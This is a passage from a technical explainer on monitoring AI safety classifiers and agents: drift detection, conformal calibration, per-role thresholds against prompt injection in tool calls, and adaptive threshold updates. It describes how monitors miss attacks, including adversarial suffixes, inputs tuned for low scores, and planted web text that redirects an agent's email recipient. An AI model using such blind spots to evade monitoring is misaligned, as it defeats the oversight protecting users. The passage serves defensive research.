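The alarm level has to be higher than most of these chance differences, and the detector has many opportunities to raise a false alarm because it makes a new comparison after every prompt. Leong therefore ran it on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The goal was a false alarm in about 3% of unshifted streams. The level is imprecise because it depends on the two or three highest values. It also applies only to streams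 of about 500 prompts, the length tested, whereas sequential tests with proven error control can cover a stream of any length.

### The 800 runs

Two of the classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, have 86 million parameters each, and Leong trained them on WildGuardMix, a set of labelled prompts. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five collections:

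- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- harmful prompts rewritten in a mix of languages (code-switching)
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public databases, which Leong calls temporal shift
- harmful prompts with added text designed to mislead a classifier (adversarial suffixes).

The experiment had 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Each run also had a control, a stream of 500 harmless prompts with no shift. Leong counted a *control-validated detection* only if the alarm came at or after the shift and the control triggered none.

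The detector achieved this in 694 runs, or 86.8%. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 runs the alarm came before the change, and in 45 the control set off an alarm. Seven runs had both problems.

The table gives the average delay in prompts between the change and the alarm, over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Code-switching | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Suffixes | Control-validated detection | Controls with a false alarm |
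|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 80.5% | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 84.5% | 8.0% |

Averaged over all classifiers and shifts, the delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. No classifier was fastest on every shift. The two large models took more than twice as long as the small ones to react to paraphrases, but they reacted to suffixes sooner than DeBERTa. Delays measured on one classifier or kind of shift therefore may not apply to another.

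These short delays depend on how abrupt the simulated changes were. At prompt 501, every stream switched from entirely harmless traffic to one of the five collections. Most of the changes measured in real use, described earlier, were much smaller and slower.

False alarms occurred on 5.6% of the controls, almost twice the intended rate. If each stretch of 500 prompts behaved like a control, a service that handles 100,000 prompts a day would have about 11 false alarms a day. The 5.6% is not an independent estimate, because one of the 50 streams used to set the alarm level contained the same 500 prompts as every control.

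### Why an alarm does not measure accuracy

In most of Leong's streams, harmful prompts replace harmless ones. A classifier that works correctly gives the harmful prompts high scores, and these can set off the alarm. A rise in the share of unsafe cases changes the overall distribution of scores but does not by itself change either of a monitor's error rates, as explained in the first section.

Harmless text can also set off the alarm. Leong's software cut every shifted prompt to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 long texts, this removed the harmful passage and left only the harmless text around it. The detector still raised an alarm in every run with these texts, and for DeBERTa it did so sooner than with paraphrases. The harmless text probably contributed to the change in scores.

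Errors can also increase without triggering an alarm. After a change in safety policy, for example, the classifier may miss much more unsafe content while its scores stay the same. Inputs optimised to get low scores from a particular classifier may not trigger an alarm either, because their scores resemble those of harmless prompts.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues produced a similar failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by slightly altering the embeddings that a safety classifier receives, as an update to the underlying model might do. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its errors came with high confidence. Confidence can therefore remain fairly high when accuracy collapses, although the perturbations were artificial, so the result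 does not show how often real updates have this effect.

Before language models were in wide use, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested ways of detecting shift in image data and noted that most real shifts may be benign. The paper proposed training a classifier to tell old data from new, labelling the cases that the classifier most confidently identified as new, and checking the original model's accuracy on those. This directs a few labels to the traffic that has changed most, but those cases are not a random sample, so their error rate can differ from that of the new traffic as a whole.

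Another approach is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the threshold is then the estimated accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of labelled cases, 90% of them will be above the threshold, and if only 80% of new cases are above it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. On several image and other benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But if the model is highly confident when it is wrong, as in the experiment of Sahoo and colleagues, the estimate will be too high.

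Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use more information than a classifier's score. They train small models on its internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong, with separate models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. If the classifier passes 1,000 items with an average estimated error probability of 3%, about 30 of them should be unsafe. This is closer to what an operator wants to know than a change in scores, and it can reveal harmful items that a count of blocked items leaves out because the classifier passed them. The method needs access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples for training. Its results are accurate only while the estimated probabilities match current traffic, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that drift weakens that match.

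All estimates of accuracy without new labels share this difficulty, because they rely on some relationship between the model's outputs and its errors that the shift may have changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead of changes in the data, to avoid alarms over harmless shifts. It proves that its method can detect worsening performance, but only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce an observed shift on old labelled data to estimate its effect. To do this, they need to know whether a change in the population or faulty data caused the shift, because either can produce the same pattern.

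An operator can at least make alarms more relevant to safety by choosing what to monitor. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared a monitor of the text as a whole with monitors of narrower signals, such as likely missed harm and harm related to identity. In tests on toxic comments, the narrower monitors detected risks that the general one missed.

### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a system could repair its calibration without new labels after an alarm. The system assigns each prompt a prediction set that can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on it; otherwise it abstains. The target is 90% *coverage*, meaning 90% of the sets should contain the correct label.

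After a shift, the system weights the calibration prompts by estimated density ratios, as in the previous section, and recalculates the cutoff for the prediction sets. It estimates the ratios with a logistic regression on the prompts' embeddings. To prevent extreme weights, Leong kept every ratio between 0.1 and 10.

There were 300 calibration prompts and 200 new ones. Before the shift, coverage was between 0.88 and 0.915. The table gives coverage after the shift, without and then with weights, followed by the effective sample size.

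| Classifier | Jailbreaks | Paraphrase | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.825 → 0.985 (88) | 0.395 → 0.785 (46) | 0.585 → 0.605 (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 0.790 → 0.810 (300) | 0.365 → 0.370 (300) | 0.900 → 0.900 (300) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.540 → 0.560 (300) | 0.175 → 0.190 (300) | 0.630 → 0.730 (300) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.690 → 0.765 (300) | 0.190 → 0.195 (300) | 0.470 → 0.530 (300) |

Weighting helped DeBERTa considerably on two of the three shifts. For the other three classifiers, the weights all came out equal. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, enough for the logistic regression to separate the 300 old prompts perfectly from the 200 new ones. It therefore gave every calibration prompt a density ratio near zero. The lower limit raised all of these ratios to 0.1, so every calibration prompt had the same influence and the weighting did not correct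 for the shift.

An operator who checked only for a low effective sample size would have missed the failure in these cases. With 300 weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is (300 × 0.1)²/(300 × 0.1²) = 300, the highest possible value. In the previous section, a high value meant that weighting had reduced precision only slightly. Here it meant that the weights were all the same, although the new prompts differed greatly from the old ones. The share of weights at the lower limit is a more direct warning sign. For DeBERTa, it was already 92.7% on suffixes, where weighting added only two percentage points of coverage.

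Some of the small gains with collapsed weights come from the formula. Leong gave the next prompt a fixed weight of 1, ten times the weight of each calibration prompt. This moved the cutoff from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the calibration scores, whatever the new prompts contained.

The coverage figures also show that the speed of an alarm is a poor measure of the damage a shift does. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, coverage without weights was lowest on paraphrases, which also took these classifiers' detectors the longest to notice of the three shifts in the table. This is probably because the classifiers gave many harmful paraphrases low scores, which lowered coverage and made the new scores look more like the old ones.

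### What higher coverage means here

Leong's test was not a pure covariate shift, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all labeled "harmful". Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. It can still raise coverage by giving more weight to high-scoring harmless prompts, which loosens the cutoff, but this does not necessarily make the system safer.

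For example, suppose the cutoff is 0.2, so that the set includes "safe" for scores up to 0.2 and "unsafe" for scores of at least 0.8. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.3 gets an empty set, which counts as a coverage failure, and the system abstains. If reweighting raises the cutoff to 0.9, the set includes "safe" for scores up to 0.9 and "unsafe" for scores of at least 0.1. The same prompt now gets both labels, which counts as a coverage success, but the system still abstains.

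A looser cutoff can also bring a real improvement if a harmful prompt that was previously labeled only "safe" now gets both labels. Leong did not measure set sizes or how often the system abstained, so the experiment does not show whether an improvement was real or only nominal. DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreaks rose to 0.985, well above both the target and its level before the shift, which suggests that the cutoff had become looser than necessary.

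### Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions

To prevent the collapse, Leong compressed the embeddings of the two large models to 32 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The logistic regression could no longer separate the old and new prompts perfectly. On the jailbreak shift, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. Effective sample sizes fell from 300 to 19.6 and 85.0, respectively, as expected when the weights begin to reflect a real difference.

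ShieldGemma's starting coverage of 0.690 matches its unweighted coverage in the table above. The collapsed weights had already raised coverage to 0.765, so compression may account for only about 13 points of the 20.5-point increase. Llama Guard's effective sample size is 19.6, so the top 10% of its weighted calibration scores, which determines the cutoff, carries about as much information as two cases.

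The repair was also sensitive to the number of dimensions. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong measured the gain in coverage only on the jailbreak shift, so it may not carry over to paraphrases or suffixes. That shift is named "temporal", but Leong inserted the jailbreaks at a fixed point without using their dates, so it did not compare earlier with later traffic.

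A further test suggests how an operator could recognise unreliable weights. Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of ordinary prompts into an "old" and a "new" group, so the groups did not really differ. The logistic regression still classified 94% of its training prompts correctly, but on unseen prompts its ROC-AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. Checking the regression on held-out prompts would therefore expose differences it had only memorised, but it would not rule out a collapse when old and new traffic really are easy to tell apart. DeBERTa's weights did not collapse in the same test, even though its embeddings are the same size as Text-Moderation's, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the problem.

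### False alarms on mixed harmless traffic

The harmless prompts in the main experiment all came from WildGuardMix, but real services receive more varied traffic. Leong assembled 3,768 prompts from five sources, about half from WildGuardMix and the rest from general conversations, multi-turn exchanges, creative writing and code. With the old alarm level, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm level on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

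The detector worked as designed, because the mixed prompts did have a different score distribution. The increase may understate what would happen in practice, because Leong first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts. A live service cannot remove such prompts, and their high scores would make the distribution differ even more from the reference.

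The reference therefore needs to cover the normal variety of a service's traffic, including its regular cycles. If the reference came only from weekdays, for instance, the alarm could go off every weekend. Calibrating the alarm level on whole weeks would reduce these alarms, but it would also raise the level, making real shifts harder to detect.

### Small shifts and long delays

New kinds of prompt can change the underlying KS distance by no more than their share of the traffic. A shift that affects 12% of prompts changes it by at most 0.12, so the alarm, set at 0.292, can go off only if chance differences add to the measured distance. A larger window reduces chance differences and allows a lower alarm level, but it takes longer to fill with new scores.

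Leong compared the KS detector with two methods that accumulate evidence over a longer period. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their normal average plus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the normal average is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.02, a score of 0.90 adds 0.83 and a score of 0.01 subtracts 0.06. EWMA keeps a moving average that gives less weight to older scores. Both can therefore respond to a persistent rise that is too small to stand out in any one window of 100 scores.

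| Detector | Smallest share of shifted prompts detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay when 12% of prompts are shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, window of 100 | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts (55% of streams detected) |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 prompts | 97 prompts |

When 4% of prompts are shifted, CUSUM takes 931 prompts to raise an alarm, so about 37 shifted prompts would pass first, compared with about 11 when 12% are shifted. The comparison favours CUSUM and EWMA for small persistent shifts, but Leong simulated the scores from a bell-shaped distribution and started every detector at the moment of the change. The false alarm rates also differed, at 8% for KS, 6% for CUSUM and 4% for EWMA.

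It is also unclear whether CUSUM is robust to mixed harmless traffic. In one run, its false alarm rate rose to 100%, while in another run of nominally the same experiment it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust. An operator would have to test it on representative traffic before relying on it.

Monitoring a model's internal representations may help with diluted attacks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares whole batches of prompts with attack-free traffic, using the model's hidden states instead of a classifier's scores. It reports that its test detected a set of jailbreaks better than standard tests did. Leong's test on embeddings detected all 120 shifted streams from the first full window of new prompts, but its false alarm rate, measured on only 30 unshifted windows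 per classifier, ranged from 0% to 10%.

Sandoval and Topcu tested how monitors respond to a gradual shift. They took traffic that Llama Guard 3 had classified and added items from one of ten harm categories, raising their share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They repeated this ten times for each category. A KS monitor on the classifier's scores detected all 100 shifts, when the added items had reached a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams. The monitor based on estimated errors also detected all 100, at a median share of 11.5%, but raised false alarms on 14 of the 90 clean streams. It may therefore have detected shifts slightly earlier because its setting was more sensitive, not because its signal was better.

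Even these successful detections came late. At the median shares, the KS alarm came after about 8,500 items, roughly 570 of them from the new category, and the other alarm came after about 7,300, with roughly 420 from the new category.

Updating the reference after each alarm can also cause later shifts to be missed. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced categories of harm one at a time and added the latest category to the reference traffic after each successful repair. Two of the five sequences ended with a new category that set off no alarm. Without an alarm, their procedure collected no labels, so it could not show whether the missed shift was harmless.

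## Separate thresholds for the arguments of tool calls

A threshold calibrated on all traffic can fail badly in one small category without exceeding its overall limit. In the first section's example, a monitor met its overall limit of 3% while missing 20% of unsafe cases of a rare kind. The same problem can occur within a single action by an AI agent.

An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are structured instructions to other software. A call to send an email, for example, has *arguments*, or fields, such as the recipient and the message body. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should influence the body, but text planted on the page should not change the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that a rule for the whole call must either block this harmless task or leave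 the recipient unprotected.

Fan and colleagues instead give each argument one of six roles. *Targets* are destinations such as recipients, accounts and web addresses, *credentials* are passwords and keys, and *commands* are code or queries for the tool to run. The other roles are *content*, *selectors* (which choose an object) and *controls* (which change how a tool behaves). Their system has fixed rules about which sources may supply each role. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same roles but calibrates a separate threshold for each, so the operator can set different risk budgets for roles such as targets and content.

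The score measures how much more a field resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. The system allows the field if the score is at or below the threshold, so a lower threshold is more cautious. Otherwise it restores a trusted value, or blocks the call if it has none. A *violation* is a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's intent and that the system allows. The violation rate for a role is the share of all its fields, attacked or not, that are violations.

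### How an overall budget hides one role

Let p be the share of fields that have a certain role and V the violation rate in that role. The overall violation rate is the average of the rates for all roles, weighted by their shares. This role contributes p × V, and no other role can contribute less than zero. If the overall rate is at most α, then p × V is also at most α, so

V ≤ α/p.

In Rahman and colleagues' data, targets made up about 12% of fields. A 1% overall budget therefore permits violations in up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of targets. The rate reaches this limit if every violation is in a target, which is plausible when attackers want to redirect payments or messages.

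The overall rate also depends on the mix of roles. Suppose 8% of targets are violations and no other fields are. The overall rate is then 0.96% when targets make up 12% of fields and 1.68% when they make up 21%. The share of targets ranged from 6% to 21% across the six models in the study, so an operator could exceed a 1% budget just by replacing the model.

To guarantee at most 1% for targets with an overall budget, the operator would have to lower that budget to 0.12%. Rahman and colleagues prove that a system calibrated only on overall losses cannot avoid this, because two sets of calls can have the same scores and overall losses even if all the violations are in targets in one set and in message bodies in the other. The system has to be calibrated for the worse case, so it blocks more than necessary whenever the violations are in message bodies.

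### Calibrating each role

Rahman and colleagues apply the conformal risk control rule separately to the fields of each role. Statisticians call this group-by-group calibration *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it for any division of cases into finitely many groups. If each role's violation rate is at most 1%, the overall rate is at most 1% for any mix of roles.

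Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, make the same argument for classes whose proportions change. Unlike reweighting, separate thresholds do not require the operator to estimate the new proportions, but cases within each class must keep the same distribution. The operator must also divide the calibration data among the classes, which leaves fewer cases for each threshold.

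*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured the benefit on the science questions from its template test. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. The target was again for no more than 5% of trials to exceed the 10% budget.

| Model | Trials over budget, one threshold | Trials over budget, separate thresholds |
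|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The researchers had sorted the questions by the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the failure. When they sorted the questions by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still exceeded the budget in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

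Separate thresholds do not protect against changes within a group. If a new kind of attack makes altered recipients look more like the ones users asked for, the violation rate for targets can rise while the mix of roles stays the same. Rahman and colleagues can then bound the new rate only with the general bound from the first section, α plus the total variation distance.

The share of fields under attack can also change within a role. Suppose attacks alter 0.5% of targets during calibration. A threshold that allows all of them has a violation rate of 0.5%, which is within a 1% budget. If attacks later alter 10% of targets, the violation rate rises to 10%. The operator can avoid this by calibrating only on attacked fields, just as the first section's bound on missed detections used only unsafe outputs. In the study's data, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, so measuring risk over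 all target fields gave nearly the same results as measuring it over only the attacked ones.

### Safety and completed tasks

Rahman and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from its task. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers recorded the agents' tool calls and replayed them with different thresholds, so the agents could not try something else after a blocked call.

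The clearest example of a hidden failure came from InjecAgent, where the researchers report results only for GPT-4o-mini. With a 10% overall budget, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the system allowed every attacked target. Separate thresholds allowed no violations in targets.

A 10% overall budget is much looser than a 1% budget for targets, so that comparison favours separate thresholds. In a fairer test on AgentDojo, the researchers tuned single thresholds to a 1% limit on target violations, using four ways of combining the losses from different fields. All four exceeded the limit on at least one model, with worst rates between 3.2% and 21.2%. Separate thresholds averaged no more than 0.3% on any model. The researchers computed this test's diagnostic score from the attacker's text, which a deployed system could not do.

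The next table gives averages over the six models, using the score that a deployed system could calculate. The fixed threshold and the whole-call block are simplified versions of published defences, including that of Fan and colleagues, and may perform differently from the originals.

| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are blocked | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored |
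|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One calibrated overall threshold | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 6.6% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Block on the whole call | 1.0% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 27.2% |
| Separate calibrated thresholds | 0.0% | 30.6% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate thresholds stopped every attack, but with blocking, the agents completed fewer than a third as many tasks as they did without a defence. Restoring trusted values recovered much of the loss. Even so, the agents completed more tasks in both columns with the simple block on the whole call, which let only 1.0% of attacks succeed. Separate thresholds are therefore worth using only if an operator values stopping that last 1.0%, or being able to set a budget for each role, more than the lost work.

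This drawback is partly due to small calibration sets, which often make the thresholds stricter than the budget requires. The sets contained between 145 and 531 fields, depending on the model. With a 1% budget, the rule allows no violations among 145 fields and at most four among 531. A better score would also reduce the drawback.

### Frozen thresholds under shift

The researchers then froze the thresholds and tested them in eight conditions with different attacks and models, using a 2% budget for targets. Separate thresholds stayed within this budget in every condition and every random split, while a single calibrated threshold did so 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction also stayed within the budget every time, so the advantage in this test came from separating the roles.

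When the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions, compliance fell from 100% to 97.5%, probably because the frozen thresholds were stricter than necessary and recalibration relaxed some of them.

The conformal correction made more difference with unfamiliar tools. The researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four areas and tested on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and area. Separate thresholds met the 2% budget in all 24 with the correction and in 19 without it. The corrected thresholds also blocked or changed 42% of harmless fields.

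Rahman and colleagues call these results observed compliance. They claim a certificate only when the calibration and test fields are exchangeable, or after recalibrating on new labels.

In another test, the researchers removed the word-for-word overlap that the score relies on. The score's ROC-AUC on targets fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A frozen single threshold then had an average violation rate of 4.8%, with a worst case of 60%. Recalibrated separate thresholds restored the guarantee and reduced the average to 0.04%, but they blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. The paper gives no result for frozen separate thresholds in this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recalibration.

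### Gradual drift and when to recalibrate

To simulate gradual drift, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the scores of four models over nine stages. The budget for targets was again 2%.

| Thresholds | Violation rate for targets over the nine stages |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | rose from 1.7% to 5.7% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 0.5–1.0% |
| Recalibrated threshold for each role | 0.1–0.5% |

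Fixed thresholds for each role were enough to stay within the budget, and recalibration only reduced a rate that was already acceptable. However, random noise is a limited model of drift, because new requests or attacks could move scores consistently in one direction, for example by making altered recipients look safer.

Recalibration requires labels and can cause the agent to complete fewer tasks, so Rahman and colleagues propose recalibrating only when the shift is large enough. The operator would use newly scored calls to estimate the total variation distance between old and new target fields, then recalibrate as that distance approaches the level at which the fixed thresholds exceed their budget. The paper puts that level at about 0.41 for fixed role thresholds.

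The evidence for this cutoff is weak. The correlation between distance and violation rate was 0.10 for these thresholds, so distance explained about 1% of the variation in a linear fit. The cutoff also seems to conflict with the nine-stage results, where the violation rate never exceeded 1.0%. Some individual runs may have exceeded 2% even though the averages did not, but the paper does not explain the difference.

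The theoretical bound would not give an operator a useful cutoff either, because at a distance of 0.41 it allows a violation rate of up to 43%. Finding the distance at which a particular system exceeds its budget would take labelled data from several shifts, and the next shift might behave differently. The rule is more useful as a reason to compare the likely damage with the effort of recalibrating than as a source for a cutoff of 0.41.

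Recalibration requires newly labelled fields. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that without new labels, no rule can recover the right threshold for every class under unrestricted shift. The same problem arises when thresholds are set by role instead of by class.

### Rare credentials and related fields

Credentials are among the most dangerous fields to get wrong, but each calibration split contained only 0 to 22 of them. Even with 22, the smallest budget the rule can meet is 1/23, or 4.3%. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave them enough fields for a 1% budget.

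Pooling brings back the dilution problem. For GPT-4o, the pool contained roughly 500 fields per split, including at most 22 credentials. A 1% budget allows about five violations in this pool, and if all of them involved credentials, the violation rate among credentials would exceed 20%. The researchers observed no credential violations, but they do not claim a separate certificate for credentials. Controlling the credential violation rate at 1% with 95% confidence would require about 300 credentials without a violation, and the data for all six models contained only about 91.

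Even a large number of fields can overstate the evidence, because fields from the same *episode* (one attempt at a task) may be related. For example, an agent may send several emails in one episode, and their recipients are likely to be related. Rahman and colleagues counted each field separately, so their high-probability guarantee assumes that fields with the same role are independent. No episode in their data had more than one attacked field per role, so only harmless fields could inflate the count. Harmless fields were a small minority of targets in their data but would probably be the majority in ordinary use.

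The operator can avoid this assumption by choosing one field per role at random from each episode, much as *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) draws one observation from each group. The operator can also count each episode as one case, with a loss of 1 if it contains any violation in that role. Both methods require the episodes to be independent.

### Wrong roles and trusted sources

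Separate thresholds also depend on assigning the right role to each argument. Fan and colleagues' automatic method assigned roles with 87.1% accuracy on 20 real tools. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested another method on 150 arguments from six outside services. That method missed 25.9% of the arguments that determine where a call goes or what it can access. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the violation rate for targets rose from 1.9% when 10% of role labels were wrong to 4.5% when 30% were wrong. New tools can therefore raise the risk when their arguments are assigned the wrong roles, as well as when the values are unfamiliar.

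A correct role does not help if the wrong value comes from a trusted source. For example, an agent might take the legal team's address from a company directory when the user asked it to write to a manager. Ameur and colleagues built 50 cases of this kind. A check on where each value came from allowed all 50. A check against what the user had authorised blocked all of them, but it had been given the correct authorisations for nearly every case. Rahman and colleagues count only changes caused by untrusted text as violations, so an agent could make this mistake repeatedly without using any of its risk budget.

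## Updating the threshold after every answer

An operator who soon learns whether each answer was safe can keep correcting the threshold instead of waiting for an alarm. The monitor becomes a little stricter after each unsafe output it misses and a little looser after each one it catches. This requires no density ratios and no assumption that new queries resemble old ones. However, the guarantee covers only the average over a long run of cases.

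### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the basic method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, but it also works for a monitor that has to limit missed detections. Suppose the operator stores the scores of recent unsafe outputs and always sets the threshold so that it would have missed a share αₜ of them. This share is the *level*, and it starts at the risk budget α. When the next unsafe output arrives, the error is 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it. The operator then changes the level:

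next level = current level + γ × (α − error)

The step size, γ, controls how fast the level moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a catch raises it by 0.0005, so nine catches offset one miss. If the monitor misses more than one in ten unsafe outputs, the level drifts down and the monitor becomes stricter.

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

final level − starting level = γ × (Tα − number of errors),

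and therefore

error rate − α = (starting level − final level)/(Tγ).

The level cannot move far enough to keep the right-hand side large. If it falls below zero, the monitor flags everything, so there are no misses and the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the monitor flags nothing, so every case is a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. With a starting level of α, this gives

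|error rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + γ)/(Tγ).

For 10,000 cases, the limit is (0.9 + 0.005)/(10,000 × 0.005), or about 0.018, so the error rate is between 8.2% and 11.8%. The proof requires no assumptions about how the cases arise, so the limit holds even if an attacker chooses them.

The bound is much tighter on too many misses, which is what matters for safety, than on too few. Too many misses lower the level, which can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting point, so the miss rate over 10,000 cases is at most 10.21%. Over the first 100 cases, however, the same calculation allows up to 31 misses, 21 more than the budget of ten.

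### Delay and step size

Suppose a new kind of attack raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%. The level falls by an average of 0.005 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.001 per unsafe output, so it takes about 50 unsafe outputs to fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The monitor misses about 15 of those 50, compared with five at the 10% miss rate.

In practice the level falls more slowly, because the miss rate declines as the monitor becomes stricter. If the miss rate is always three times the level, the level takes about 92 unsafe outputs to reach 0.05, and it has to fall to 0.033 before the miss rate returns to 10%.

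The monitor becomes stricter only after unsafe outputs have got through. The number of misses beyond the budget equals the fall in the level divided by γ, so moving the level from 0.10 to 0.05 requires ten excess misses, however long that takes. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, it takes about 2,500 outputs to produce 50 unsafe ones.

A step size of 0.05 would reduce the number of excess misses to one but make the level erratic. Three misses in a row, which can happen by chance, would lower the level from 0.10 to below zero. The monitor would then flag everything until seven more unsafe outputs had arrived, which would take about 350 outputs at the same 2% share.

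Gibbs and Candès show that the best step size depends on how fast the right level is changing, which the operator does not know. They chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable on their data while letting it follow visible shifts. In their main test, they predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 10% error budget. With a fixed level, the error rate strayed far from the target on several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's error rate varied about as much as a sequence of independent errors would. But they averaged errors over 500 trading days, which can hide shorter bad periods. They could also observe the true outcome every trading day for free.

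### Several step sizes, direct updates and other losses

An operator can run several step sizes at once instead of choosing one. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) describes a method for this called dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). The paper's experiments used eight step sizes between 0.001 and 0.128, each with its own level. After every case, DtACI compares each level with the highest one at which the monitor would still have caught that case. With a 10% budget, it penalizes a level that was too lax nine times as heavily as one that was too strict by the same amount. The level for the next case is an average that gives more weight to the step sizes with the smallest recent penalties.

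In a simulation where the changes were first small, then large, then small again, DtACI raised its average step size quickly when the large changes began and lowered it when they ended. A similar method that gave old and recent performance equal weight raised its step size slowly and never lowered it. When the data did not change, DtACI did slightly worse because its level kept fluctuating.

*Quantile tracking* updates the threshold itself and does not need stored scores:

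next threshold = current threshold + η × (error − α)

Here a higher threshold means more caution, as it does for the single-threshold monitor. The step size η has to suit the scale of the scores. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes the usual solution of multiplying η by the range of recent scores. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two terms to the update, one based on the running total of past errors and one that forecasts the next score.

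*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) extends the approach from yes-or-no errors to general losses, and to several risks at once. In a test on estimating distances in images, when the researchers controlled only the error over the whole image, coverage at the centre fell below the required 60% in 17% of time steps. Controlling the risk at the centre as well reduced this to 9.9%.

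Another loss in that paper counts consecutive errors and returns to zero after each success. Ten separate errors add 10 to its total, while ten in a row add 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time, the counter would average 1/9. On real data, the average was higher even when the overall error rate was on target, so the errors were clustered. An operator can limit this counter instead of the error rate to discourage long runs of errors, although the limit still applies to the counter's long-run average.

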